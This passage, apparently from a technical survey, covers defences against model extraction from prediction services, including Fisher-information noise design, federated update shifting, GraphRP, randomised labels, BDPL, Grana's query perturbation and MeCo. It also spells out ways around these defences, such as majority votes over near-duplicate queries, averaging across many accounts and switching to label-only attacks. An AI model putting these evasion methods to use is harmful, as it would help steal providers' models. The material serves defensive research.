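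Farokhi and Sandberg acknowledge that the result depends on squared error being the right measure of utility loss. If customers care about the average absolute error instead, the best density has a slightly different shape, though normal noise stays within 2 per cent of the minimum.

### Noise with a limited range

Normally distributed noise occasionally produces a very large error, which is unacceptable for some services. Farokhi and Sandberg give the example of a server that publishes household electricity use and must not report impossible negative values. They therefore also solve the problem for noise confined to an interval, with a density that falls to zero at both ends.

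If the density is written as γ = u², the information becomes J = 4∫u′(w)² dw. The task is then to find the curve u with the smallest average squared slope that is zero at both ends and whose square has an area of 1. On the interval from −a to a, the solution is half a cosine wave, so the best density is

γ(w) = (1/a) cos²(πw/2a), with J = π²/a²

The same equation describes a quantum particle trapped in a box, which explains Farokhi's title. His paper gives the minimum as π²/a, which cannot be right, because doubling the scale of the noise must divide J by four.

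The variance of this noise is (1/3 − 2/π²)a², or about 0.131a². Its Fisher information is π²/a², so limiting the range raises the information 29 per cent above that of normal noise with equal variance. Farokhi and Sandberg report a much larger squared error, about 0.28L², for noise between 0 and L, but 0.25L² of it comes from the mean of the noise, which any user can subtract.

The following table applies these results to the ten-weight linear model from the previous section. The noise variance is 0.01 in every row. The last column gives the approximate number of evenly spread unit-length queries at which the lower bound on total squared parameter error falls to 0.001.

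| Noise | Largest possible error | J | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | unlimited | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cosine-squared | 0.277 | 129 | 775 |
| Laplace | unlimited | 200 | 500 |

The best choice of noise shape therefore halves the Fisher information compared with Laplace noise. Tripling the standard deviation would reduce it by a factor of nine, but would also multiply the squared error for customers by nine. A service that returns probabilities can keep them between 0 and 1 more simply by adding normal noise and clipping the results to that range. Clipping only processes the noisy answers, so it cannot add information about θ, although it biases answers close to 0 or 1.

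### From a database to a model

Farokhi and Sandberg prove that when the response is a single number, the best noise density is the same for linear and nonlinear queries. Because J separates from the gradient, the result applies directly to extraction, with derivatives taken with respect to θ instead of the database entries.

When a response consists of several numbers, the optimal normal noise has a covariance matrix proportional to (CCᵀ)^½, where C is the matrix that maps the secret to the response. Numbers that depend more strongly on the secret get more noise. For separate queries to a model, this rule makes the noise variance for each query proportional to the length of the gradient g(x).

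The rule suits a fixed set of database questions, but an extraction attacker chooses the queries. Suppose a linear model accepts queries of length 1 and 3, customers send equal numbers of each, and the provider allows an average noise variance of 0.01. The trace of the Fisher matrix for one response is the query's squared length divided by the noise variance.

| Noise variance | Length 1 | Length 3 | Trace from one query of each length | Highest trace from one query |
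|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Proportional to length | 0.005 | 0.015 | 800 | 600 |
| Proportional to squared length | 0.002 | 0.018 | 1,000 | 500 |

Farokhi and Sandberg's rule minimises the information that the customers' mix of queries would reveal. An attacker, however, would send only the most informative queries. The provider's best defence against that attacker is noise with variance proportional to the query's squared length, which makes all queries equally informative.

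In a nonlinear model, the gradient also depends on θ. If the noise level follows the gradient, the size of the noise reveals something about θ, and for normal noise the Fisher matrix gains an extra term, 2∇σ∇σᵀ/σ². An attacker could estimate the noise level by repeating a query and measuring the spread of the answers.

### Hiding the parameters of controllers and sensors

*Parameter Privacy versus Control Performance* studies a control problem in which the adversary tries to learn a machine's dynamics, i.e. how its next state depends on its current state and the controller's commands. The controller has to keep the machine close to a target at low cost, and the paper adds a Fisher-information penalty to that cost. As noted in the previous section, the best noise for such a controller depends on the machine's state. This fits the table above, because a large state reveals more about the dynamics,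 just as a long query reveals more about the weights.

The penalty does not change the best linear feedback rule, so the privacy comes entirely from the noise. The paper also proves that the policy is optimal in the worst case, where the adversary knows every other input and output. In that case, the policy maximises the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator could have. Defences against extraction need a similarly pessimistic assumption, because the attacker knows every query and every response.

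Independent noise averages out. *A Model Randomization Approach to Statistical Parameter Privacy* gives the example of sensor readings whose mean is secret, which an attacker can estimate as closely as they like by averaging enough noisy readings. The paper instead draws a random substitute for the secret parameter once and keeps it fixed. A filter then transforms the readings so that they have exactly the distribution they would have if the substitute were the true parameter. An attacker therefore learns no more about the true parameter from any number of readings than from the substitute itself. The paper measures this leakage by mutual information, not Fisher information.

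In its simulated example, the secret is whether a room is empty or has one person in it, and the attacker sees 50 carbon-dioxide readings. The substitute can take six values between 0 and 1. A leakage of 0.69 would reveal the secret completely. Lowering the permitted leakage from 0.68 to 0.3 raised the error rate of one estimator more than a hundredfold, and the filter changed the readings by about 0.8 per cent. The paper's general lower bound on the attacker's error is never above zero for a secret with two equally likely values, so it gives no useful guarantee here. A sharper version of the same inequality shows that at a leakage of 0.3 any attacker errs at least 13 per cent of the time.

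A prediction service could imitate this by perturbing the weights θ once and serving the perturbed model. The original weights would then have the same protection however many queries the attacker made, but the attacker could still copy the served function exactly.

### Shifting the updates in federated learning

Kherani and Mitra's ModShift, introduced in the previous section, makes an eavesdropper's Fisher matrix singular by adding the same number to every coordinate of a device's update. The matrix is singular if raising every coordinate of the true update by 1 lowers the added number by 1, so that the eavesdropper sees no change. For example, a device can subtract the average of the coordinates, the first coordinate, or the coordinate with the largest absolute value.

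If the device subtracts the first coordinate of a 60-coordinate update from each of the others, one eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix falls to zero, 58 stay the same, and the last grows sixtyfold. The trace rises from 60 to 118, in units of the original information per coordinate. A designer who minimised the trace would therefore reject this scheme, even though it makes an unbiased estimate of the whole update impossible. A small trace limits what an attacker can learn about every direction, while a singular matrix may hide only one.

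In *MaxModShift*, Kherani and Mitra (2026) found that some kinds of shift in their first design barely changed the eavesdropper's loss on a handwritten digit classification task. The new version keeps the singular matrix but allows any shift direction that the devices and the server have agreed on. It sets the size of the shift to push the eavesdropper's model as far away as the transmission power limit allows.

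The tests used the same simulated regression as ModShift. At every power limit tested, the better of the two new variants left the eavesdropper with a higher loss than ModShift did, while using 24 per cent of ModShift's transmission power. Another comparison was with adding normally distributed noise, which the devices report to the server so that the server can subtract it. This needed at least four times as much power as the new scheme and left the eavesdropper with a loss about 10,000 times lower. It used more power partly because the noise stayed equally large while the updates shrank, and a schedule that reduced the noise would have saved power. The noise scheme also has to send all 60 noise values over the secret channel, whereas the shift needs one number.

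### A defence for graph networks

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Fisher information to the extraction of graph neural networks from a prediction service. These networks classify graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The defence, GraphRP, assumes that customers send graphs similar to the private training data and that attackers, who lack those data, send dissimilar ones.

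For each query, GraphRP computes statistics of the graph's structure, including the number of connections at each node and the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the connections. It compares these statistics with five prototypes of the training graphs to compute a gate α, which is close to 0 for familiar structures and close to 1 for unfamiliar ones. At every layer, the defence adds α times a fixed vector δ to the hidden features, the numbers the network passes from one layer to the next. The vector δ is trained to preserve predictions for familiar graphs and change those for unfamiliar graphs as much as possible.

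Fisher information has the opposite role here. The matrix I_h measures how sharply the predicted probabilities respond to the hidden features, and the defender wants a shift along directions in which this response is strong. To second order, a shift ε = αδ changes the predictions by ½εᵀI_hε in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The theorem states that

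(copy's loss − target's loss on customers' graphs) ≥ E[½α²δᵀI_hδ] − 2M·TV

The average is over the attacker's queries. M is an upper limit on the loss, and TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of customers' and attackers' graphs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof assumes that the copy perfectly reproduces the served function on the attacker's queries, so it applies to an attacker who successfully copies the wrong function.

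The bound guarantees nothing in the setting Wen and colleagues designed the defence for. Its first term approximates a loss and so cannot exceed M, which makes the right-hand side zero or negative once TV reaches one half. But the gate works only if customers' and attackers' graphs are easy to tell apart. Wen and colleagues report that it ranks a random attack query above a random customer query more than 91 per cent of the time, which requires TV above 0.57. The proof also assumes that the target's own loss is nearly zero, although the undefended target is right only 66 per cent of the time on ENZYMES, one of the data sets.

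The evidence for GraphRP is therefore experimental. The attackers trained copies on the target's predicted probabilities, using ten times as many queries as there were training graphs. The table gives accuracies in per cent for copies with one common architecture, GraphSAGE. MeCo, an earlier defence, was the strongest competitor on all three data sets.

| Data set | Copy, no defence | Copy, MeCo | Copy, GraphRP | Target, no defence | Target, GraphRP |
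|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 76.5 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| ENZYMES | 56.1 | 48.2 | 36.4 | 66.3 | 64.7 |
| NCI1 | 63.5 | 58.6 | 52.1 | 84.5 | 81.6 |

GraphRP's margin over other defences was sometimes much smaller. With another architecture on ENZYMES, the copy reached 54.5 per cent under GraphRP and 55.1 per cent under the next best defence. The paper reports a utility loss below 2 per cent, but the target model lost 3 percentage points on NCI1. Computing the graph statistics added about 8 per cent to the running time.

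On NCI1, the copy's accuracy stayed near 55 per cent as the query budget rose from 0.5 to 5 times the standard. GraphRP adds no random noise that extra queries could average out. With more queries, the attacker learns the served function more precisely on unfamiliar graphs, but its behaviour there is a poor guide to its behaviour on familiar ones.

An adaptive attacker should therefore look for queries that keep the gate closed. Wen and colleagues tested one who trained a generator to imitate the structure of customers' graphs, and on MUTAG the copy's accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 61.5 per cent. In a second set of results, adaptive attackers produced less accurate copies than ordinary ones did. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so these results suggest that the adaptive attack was weak. When private training graphs made up 10 per cent of the attackers'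 queries, accuracy reached 63.6 per cent. An attacker with a large collection of similar molecules would not need to generate imitations, because the real molecules would keep the gate closed, as a customer's queries do, and the answers would be nearly unperturbed.

### Randomised labels

A service that returns only labels cannot add normal noise to them, but it can flip some at random. Local differential privacy limits how much such a response reveals. A randomised response satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two true answers v and v′ and any response z,

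P(z | v) ≤ e^ε P(z | v′)

Seeing the response can then shift the odds between any two true answers by a factor of at most e^ε. For yes-or-no labels, the standard method flips the true label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, this flips about 27 per cent of labels.

Flipping reduces the Fisher information in the labels of a logistic regression that samples them, as in the previous section. It multiplies the gap between the probability of a 1 and one half by 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which equals tanh(ε/2), so any effect of θ on that probability shrinks by the same factor. Fisher information is the square of that effect divided by the variance of the label. For a query with p = 0.5, the variance stays at 0.25, so a fraction tanh²(ε/2) of the information remains. At ε = 1 the fraction is 0.21, and the attacker needs about 4.7 times as many queries for the same precision.

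| ε | Labels flipped | Information remaining | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.25% | 401 times as many |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 6.0% | 17 times as many |
| 1 | 26.9% | 21% | 4.7 times as many |
| 2 | 11.9% | 58% | 1.7 times as many |

The reduction is larger for clear-cut cases, because the flips add the most randomness where the label had little to begin with. In the credit example, the query (1, 0) has p = 0.924, and at ε = 1 only 7 per cent of the information remains. This hurts customers, because a label that was almost always the same is now wrong about a quarter of the time.

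Under any method that satisfies local differential privacy, including methods for answers with many possible values, the randomised response carries at most (e^ε − 1)² times the Fisher information of the true answer, in every direction of θ. This is because the score of the response is the average score of the true answer, given that response. The score averages zero before the response is seen, and seeing the response can change the probability of each true answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The cap is 1.1 per cent at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is above 100 per cent and has no effect, since processing cannot add information.

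Statisticians developed bounds of this kind for surveys and similar studies, where each person randomises their own data and an honest researcher estimates a quantity from the results. *Privacy-Preserving Cramér-Rao Lower Bound* reports that Barnes, Chen and Özgür used Fisher information in 2020 to bound the researcher's accuracy under local differential privacy. It objects that their work covers only strong privacy (small ε) and that most bounds in this literature contain unspecified constants. In model extraction, the attacker does the estimating, so the provider wants the loss of accuracy that the researcher tries to avoid.

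The same paper proves an exact cap for numerical answers. It uses a version of differential privacy in which the permitted factor is e^(ε·distance), so that close answers must be harder to tell apart than distant ones. The score of the response with respect to the true answer then has length at most ε, and its Fisher information is at most ε². A prediction service's response to the query x therefore carries Fisher information of at most ε²g(x)g(x)ᵀ about θ. Laplace noise reaches the cap. Normal noise does not satisfy this definition for any ε, because a sufficiently extreme response can shift the odds by any factor. Farokhi and Sandberg note that it does satisfy a weaker version that permits a small probability of failure. A provider who wants the stricter guarantee must therefore accept more Fisher information than normal noise of the same variance would give.

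Deterministic labels have no useful Fisher information, as the previous section explained, but an attacker can still remove random flips by repeating a query and taking the majority answer. When the flips are drawn independently for each answer at ε = 1, the majority of 21 answers is wrong only 1.1 per cent of the time.

### Randomising only near the decision boundary

Flipping a quarter of all labels would ruin most services. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) instead proposes a boundary differentially private layer, which randomises labels only for queries within a distance Δ of the decision boundary. The paper observes that attacks on label-only services concentrate their queries near the boundary, whereas most customers' queries lie far from it.

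The layer first checks whether a query is that close. It moves each feature up and down by Δ, one at a time, and gets the model's label at each resulting point. For a model with 113 features, this takes 226 extra predictions per query. If any of these labels differs from the original, the query is in the sensitive zone, and the layer flips its label with probability ½ − ½√tanh(ε/2). It stores the result so that repeating the query returns the same answer.

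For a pair of queries in the zone, the guarantee is that, given the two responses, the odds of the true labels being the same must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. This ε is different from the ε of local differential privacy. At ε = 1 the layer flips 16 per cent of the labels in the zone. The main experiments used ε = 0.01, where it flips 46 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues attacked logistic regressions and small neural networks trained on two public data sets, on mushrooms and incomes. With features scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and Δ = 1/8, the layer lowered the agreement between copy and target on sensitive queries by up to 12 per cent. In three of the four experiments, more than 80 per cent of responses stayed correct after 20,000 queries. The layer reduced agreement near the boundary by 5 to 7 per cent more than flipping labels everywhere at a rate that gave the same overall agreement. The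 width of the zone mattered more than ε, which reduced agreement by at most 4 per cent when lowered from 0.64 to 0.01.

The guarantee covers only two responses at a time, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that an attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. The cache stops exact repetition, but an attacker can send 1,000 slightly different queries, all close together on one side of the boundary, and each answer is randomly kept or flipped independently of the others. Even at ε = 0.01, the majority answer is correct almost 99 per cent of the time. For a linear classifier, the zone is a strip centred on the boundary, so an attacker can also locate the boundary by finding where the random answers begin on each side and taking the midpoint.

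Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* that the agreement in Zheng and colleagues' experiments could come close to 90 per cent when the attacker used many queries. They blame the fixed ε, which gives the noise the same distribution for every response. In their attack on noisy numerical scores, the attacker repeats each query, averages the answers and solves equations using the averages. The attacker doubles the number of repetitions until a 95 per cent confidence interval for each answer is narrow enough.

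Yan and colleagues propose a defence that monitors how much of the model users have learned so far, including users who work together, and increases the noise as that amount grows. They report that this resists their attack. To keep the total Fisher information finite over an unlimited number of responses, the noise variance σ² must grow fast enough for the sum of 1/σ² to converge. If the variance starts at 0.01 and grows with the square of the number of responses, an attacker never obtains more than about 1.64 times the information in the first response. By the hundredth response, however, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and if the monitor counts all accounts together, honest customers receive that noise too.

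## Perturbing the query before the model sees it

A provider can also perturb the query instead of the response. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, analysed this defence for linear and logistic regression. The aim was to cause an error in the attacker's estimate that persists even after infinitely many queries, which independent noise on responses cannot do. The service perturbs every query, so it doesn't need to distinguish attackers from customers.

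### A bias that more queries do not remove

Suppose the target computes f(x) = α + βx. The service returns f(g(x)), where

g(x) = x + γ(x + λε)

Here ε is a fresh standard normal draw for each query, and γ and λ are constants that the provider keeps secret. Substituting g(x) into the model gives

y = α + (1 + γ)βx + βγλε

For an attacker who knows x, this is an ordinary linear model with slope (1 + γ)β and normal noise. Least squares and maximum likelihood therefore both converge to (1 + γ)β rather than β. The bias arises because the change to the query is correlated with the query, which econometricians call endogeneity. If the service had added only independent noise to x, the average response would still have been α + βx, and the attacker would have found the true slope.

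The service's response differs from the true one by βγ(x + λε). When customers' inputs average zero, the utility loss is therefore

(βγ)²(Var(x) + λ²)

For inputs with another mean, the average of x² replaces Var(x).

With β = 3, γ = 0.2, λ = 0.5 and Var(x) = 1, the attacker's slope converges to 3.6, which is 20 per cent too high. The utility loss is 0.36 × 1.25 = 0.45, of which 0.36 comes from the systematic part of the change and 0.09 from the random part. The typical error is the square root of this loss, 0.67, or 22 per cent of the true responses' standard deviation of 3. For a linear model this percentage is always at least γ, so a provider who wants to bias the slope by 20 per cent has to distort the responses by at least 20 per cent of their standard deviation.

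The random part adds almost nothing to the attacker's error. By Grana's formula for small samples, 100 queries drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 leave an expected squared error of 0.36 from the bias and less than 0.001 from the noise. Just two queries, at x = 10 and x = −10, determine the served slope with a standard deviation of about 0.02. λ is useful mainly because it gives the attacker another unknown.

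### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who knows λ can undo the defence. The responses reveal the served slope, β̂ = (1 + γ)β, and the standard deviation of the noise around the fitted line, Σ̂ = |βγλ|. If βγ is positive, dividing Σ̂ by λ gives βγ, which is exactly the bias, so

β = β̂ − Σ̂/λ

In the example, equation 10 in Grana's paper gives 3.6 − 0.3/0.5 = 3.0. The wording of Proposition 3 omits the division by λ and would incorrectly give 3.3. The proposition also mistakenly defines Σ̂² as the sum of the squared residuals instead of their average.

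The formula needs an assumption about signs, because a standard deviation doesn't show whether βγ is positive or negative. If γ were negative, the attacker would have to add the 0.6 instead of subtracting it, and the answer would be 4.2. The attacker can get the sign of β from β̂, which has the same sign whenever γ is above −1. An attacker who knows λ but not the sign of γ therefore has two candidates, and a rough idea of the right value is enough to choose between them.

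Without λ, the attacker has two observable quantities and three unknowns. All the following settings produce exactly the same distribution of responses to every query:

| β | γ | λ | Served slope | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1875 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 0.029 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 4.2 | −0.143 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

So β is not identifiable, in the sense defined in the section on Fisher information, no matter which queries the attacker sends or how many. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of extraction attacks and defences, describes the result as a proof that query perturbation prevents the theft of parameters from linear and logistic regressions. The proof covers only attackers who cannot correct for the bias, and whether a real attacker can do so depends on what they can guess.

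A provider with paying customers won't tolerate very large errors, so an attacker might assume γ is at most 0.25, which puts β at 2.88 or more. If the attacker also assumes γ is positive and λ lies between 0.25 and 1, β is at most 3.3. Together these assumptions place β within about 10 per cent of its true value. An attacker with some real outcomes, such as a lender's own record of defaults, could also check whether the served predictions overshoot and estimate γ from that. Grana suggests adding independent noise to the response as well. This introduces a fourth unknown, so knowing λ alone no longer reveals β.

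A provider could serve the same function without changing the query, by storing a slope of 3.6 and adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each response. For a linear model, the defence amounts to perturbing the parameters once and keeping the result, like the fixed random substitute in the previous section. Changing the query makes a difference only when the model is nonlinear.

### Why logistic regression loses less accuracy

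An attacker who converts a logistic regression's probabilities to log-odds will again find a slope of (1 + γ)β. Customers, however, usually care about the probabilities, and the logistic curve is nearly flat where these approach 0 or 1. The function g moves large queries the most, but most of them fall on the flat parts of the curve, where moving them changes the probabilities little.

Grana simulated a model with α = 2, β = 3, λ = 1 and Var(x) = 8.3. The error in the log-odds grew quadratically with γ, while the error in the probabilities stayed small. The table uses the same α and β with γ = 0.2 and leaves out the random part.

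| Query x | True log-odds | Served log-odds | True probability | Served probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −7 | −8.8 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.6 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 11 | 12.8 | 0.99998 | 0.999997 |

The argument is weak for the query x = −1. This model's decision boundary lies at x = −0.67 rather than at zero, so g already changes the query noticeably where the curve is steep, and the probability drops by 10 percentage points.

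The low average error also depends on how widely the inputs are spread. If they are spread evenly from −5 to 5 (a variance of 8.3), only about a quarter of customers have a true probability between 0.02 and 0.98, and the typical error, including the random part, is about 5 percentage points. For normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1, it rises to about 9 points. A lender whose applicants are mostly borderline cases would therefore see much larger errors from this defence than the simulation suggests. Grana notes that the low error comes from this particular g and leaves open which function would be best.

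### Letting errors cancel

With several inputs, the provider can choose a separate γ for each one and use the correlations between the inputs. Suppose two inputs each have a slope of 3 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = −0.2, the attacker estimates slopes of 3.6 and 2.4, both wrong by 20 per cent. The systematic error in a response is 0.6(x₁ − x₂). Since the inputs tend to rise and fall together, most of this error cancels, and its mean square is 0.144, compared with 0.72 for uncorrelated inputs.

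Grana's text describes drawing noise independently for each input, but the noise term in Proposition 4, λ²(β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂)², is correct only if both inputs share one draw of ε. For independent draws, the term is λ²((β₁γ₁)² + (β₂γ₂)²), which agrees with the paper's footnote on larger numbers of inputs. In the example with λ = 0.5, independent draws add 0.18 to the utility loss. A shared draw adds nothing because its effects on the two inputs cancel exactly, which makes the service deterministic and lets anyone copy it exactly with three queries.

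Customers benefit from the cancellation only if their queries follow the usual correlation. An applicant who asks what would happen if only their income rose gets the full 20 per cent error in the answer.

### How the spread of the answers leaks information

Noise in the query can itself reveal something about the parameters, because the model multiplies the noise by them. The simplest case is a service that returns y = β(x + ε), where ε is normal with a variance λ² that the attacker knows. The response has mean βx and standard deviation s = |β|λ, and both depend on β. The mean contributes x²/s² to the Fisher information. The spread contributes 2(ds/dβ)²/s², the extra term that appeared in the previous section for noise whose size depends on θ. Since ds/dβ is λ in absolute value,

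I(β) = x²/(β²λ²) + 2/β²

For β = 3 and λ = 0.5, the query x = 1 gives 0.444 + 0.222 = 0.667 of Fisher information about β. The query x = 0 still gives 0.222, although the noiseless model would return 0 for any β. At x = 0, the squares of the noisy answers average β²λ², so an attacker who knows λ can estimate the size of β, but not its sign. With 1,000 queries at x = 0, the Cramér–Rao lower bound on the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is 2.2 per cent of β.

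Increasing λ does not help here because the second term does not contain λ. Even a hundred times as much noise would leave the 2.2 per cent unchanged. If noise is added to the response instead, with a fixed variance of 2.25 to match, the Fisher information is x²/2.25, which is 0.444 at x = 1 and zero at x = 0. For the same error to customers, the Fisher information at x = 1 is therefore 50 per cent higher with query noise than with response noise.

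Keeping λ secret closes this leak. An attacker can then learn only the product of β and λ from the spread, and the information about β that remains after allowing for the unknown λ is exactly x²/(β²λ²).

The leak also matters less for a model with many weights. If every input receives independent noise of the same size, the spread of the responses depends only on the length of θ, so it gives information about only one direction in parameter space. In the earlier ten-weight example, with θ of length 1 and λ = 0.1, the mean of each response contributes 100 to the trace of the Fisher matrix and the spread contributes 2.

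In a nonlinear model, the spread of answers at a query is roughly λ times the length of the gradient of f with respect to x. Answers vary more where the function is steep, so an attacker can measure the steepness at a query by repeating it, without sending neighbouring queries. The theorem of Shao and colleagues on recognising derived language models has a similar set-up, with normally distributed inputs that the observer does not see. For their single unit with weight W, the information in the output is 2/W², the same as for the query x = 0 above.

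### Copying the served function

An attacker who only wants predictions does not need β. In the first example, a copy with slope 3.6 has an average squared error of 0.36 relative to the true model, while the responses that customers pay for have an error of 0.45. As with response noise, the copy is more accurate than the service because it leaves out the random part. The copy also gets more accurate as the provider keeps the service closer to the true model.

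Grana concedes that an attacker with enough queries can approximate the served function, and aims to hide only the original parameters. Grana nevertheless claims that the defence protects against people who steal parameters to replicate the service. That claim seems too strong, since an approximation of the served function should satisfy anyone who was satisfied with the service.

Some attackers want the parameters themselves. Grana's example is a service that predicts whether a person will buy a product, given whether that person has seen an advertisement. A firm considering advertising could steal the model to learn the advertisement's average effect and decide how much to pay for it. If the true effect is 3 extra sales per hundred people but the slope in the served predictions implies 3.6, the firm will overestimate the value of advertising by a fifth.

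But an honest customer who also asks about the same person with and without the advertisement and subtracts the answers gets the same wrong effect. The defence suits a service whose customers need individual predictions and have no legitimate reason to compare them. It also requires a model that accepts altered inputs, such as a regression that can handle an advertisement "seen" 1.2 times, so it does not work with a model that expects a category.

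### A different γ for each user

Grana expects that a provider facing a strategic attacker would randomise γ and λ, but does not work out how. The provider could, for example, draw γ once for each account. Each account would then get a stable service with its own bias, which repeated queries from that account would not remove.

An attacker with many accounts can average the estimates from each. If γ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true β is 3, the estimate from one account has a typical error of 0.6. Averaging over 100 accounts reduces the error to 0.06, and averaging over 24,000, the number in Anthropic's case, reduces it to 0.004. A non-zero mean for γ would leave some bias in the average, but only if the attacker did not know the mean.

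If λ is the same for everyone, an attacker can recover β from a few accounts without knowing either constant in advance. For each account, the noise has standard deviation λ times the distance between the served slope and β. Suppose three accounts have γ = 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. Their slopes are 3.6, 2.7 and 3.3, and their noise levels are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. The first two accounts fit either β = 3 with λ = 0.5 or β = 1.8 with λ = 0.167. The third account rules out the second fit, which would imply a noise level of 0.25 instead of 0.15.

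Drawing λ separately for each account blocks this calculation but allows a simpler attack. Because γ multiplies both the noise and the bias, an account with very little noise probably has a γ close to zero, and so a slope close to β. The attacker can open many accounts and use the slope from the one with the least noise. Adding independent noise to the responses would hide which account that is, but would make customers' answers even less accurate. Using a single secret γ for all accounts avoids these attacks, and the provider doesn't have to explain to two customers why they got systematically different answers to the same question.

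### Image generators

Grana left neural networks to future experiments. In a nonlinear model, even unbiased query noise shifts the average response by about half the noise variance times the second derivative of the function. If f(x) = x² and the noise has a variance of 0.04, repeated answers average x² + 0.04. An attacker who averages answers therefore recovers a smoothed version of the target, but customers get the smoothed version too.

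Several later defences perturb queries more selectively. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Guiga and Roscoe protect image classifiers by adding noise only to unimportant pixels. They find these pixels with Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction.

*Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) studies networks that generate images. A user sends a latent code (a list of random numbers), and the network turns it into an image. Under the linear interpolation defence, the service picks two submitted codes at random and generates images from nine points on the line between them, repeating until it has enough images. A second version, semantic interpolation, moves a code along directions that correspond to visible features such as age, glasses or a smile.

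Both versions return images that are more alike than a random sample. They also use codes unlike those the network was trained on. For example, a typical code of 512 standard normal numbers has length 22.6, while the midpoint between two such codes has length 16. Hu and Pang tested the defences on a generator of celebrity faces. Every defence made the copies worse, but linear interpolation became less effective as the number of queries grew. Semantic interpolation and adding normal noise to the images remained more effective, though an attacker might be able to filter out the noise.

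Perturbing queries to a face generator is meant to keep copied models from matching the distribution of real faces. If attackers instead want to match the generator's own output, there seems to be little defence other than limiting the number of queries, because they can always learn the served function from the samples they receive. Perturbation also gives honest users less control, since a customer who sends the code for a particular face gets a different one.

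### Replacing a query with another

A more theoretical approach treats the perturbation as a random replacement of one query by another. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, let the provider randomise the query, the response or both. When only the query changes, they minimise

E[KL(true response, served response)] + β₁ I(X; X̃)

The first term measures the utility loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and served response distributions. I(X; X̃) is the mutual information between the user's query X and its replacement X̃, and the weight β₁ sets the balance between the two terms.

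For a deterministic classifier, the solution draws the replacement query from a common pool and favours queries with the same label as the original. The probability of a correct response therefore depends only on the original query's label, so randomising the labels directly would give the same served function. With two equally common labels and β₁ = 1, the served label is correct 78 per cent of the time. If the service draws a fresh replacement each time, a majority vote over repeated queries recovers the true label, as it does when labels are flipped at random.

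The penalty measures how well the replacement reveals the user's query, which the attacker already knows. It does not measure how much the responses reveal about θ. Wang, Xiang and colleagues leave open how the penalty affects how quickly an attacker learns particular models. Their experiments randomise only the responses, so they do not test query perturbation.

### Learned query noise for image classifiers

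MeCo, the defence that came closest to GraphRP in the previous section's comparison on graphs, has been tested most extensively. Wang, Shen and colleagues designed it to stop attackers who have no real images and generate artificial ones as queries (*Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, 2023). A small additional network takes each query and fresh random numbers and computes a perturbation to add to the image. The provider trains this network together with the target model, on training images shifted to make them harder to classify. The training penalises wrong labels and changes in the predicted probabilities, so the perturbation has little effect on images like the training data, but the training doesn't limit its effect on artificial images.

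The noise also disrupts how these attackers improve their queries. They estimate gradients from pairs of nearly identical images, and MeCo perturbs the two images differently, which spoils the estimate just as adding independent noise to the responses does.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the accuracy of the copies in per cent for ResNet-18, a common architecture. The DFME attack uses the predicted probabilities, and the DFMS-HL attack uses only labels.

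| Data set | Attack | Queries | Copy, no defence | Copy, best other defence | Copy, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 20 million | 87.4 | 78.1 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL | 8 million | 84.7 | 84.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 200 million | 58.7 | 38.7 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL | 10 million | 72.6 | 71.8 | 59.3 |

MeCo had little effect on customers. The target's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 94.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7 to 75.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. The predicted probabilities changed by a total of 0.10 and 0.31 per image respectively, while the competing defences changed them by 1.0. MeCo also answered queries at least 17 times as fast as the best-performing competitors, which solve an optimisation problem for every response.

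The drop from 87.4 to 51.7 per cent overstates the protection, however, because an attacker who receives probabilities can keep only the most likely label and run DFMS-HL. This should yield a copy with about 77 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, using fewer than half as many queries, and about 59 per cent on CIFAR-100, using a twentieth as many. Against an attacker who picks the better method, MeCo therefore lowers the copy's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

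Wang, Shen and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers on CIFAR-10. One added its own random perturbations to the queries and reached 25.8 per cent. The other ran DFME with labels instead of probabilities and reached 41.2 per cent. Both did worse than the ordinary attack, so these tests were weak, as were the adaptive tests of GraphRP.

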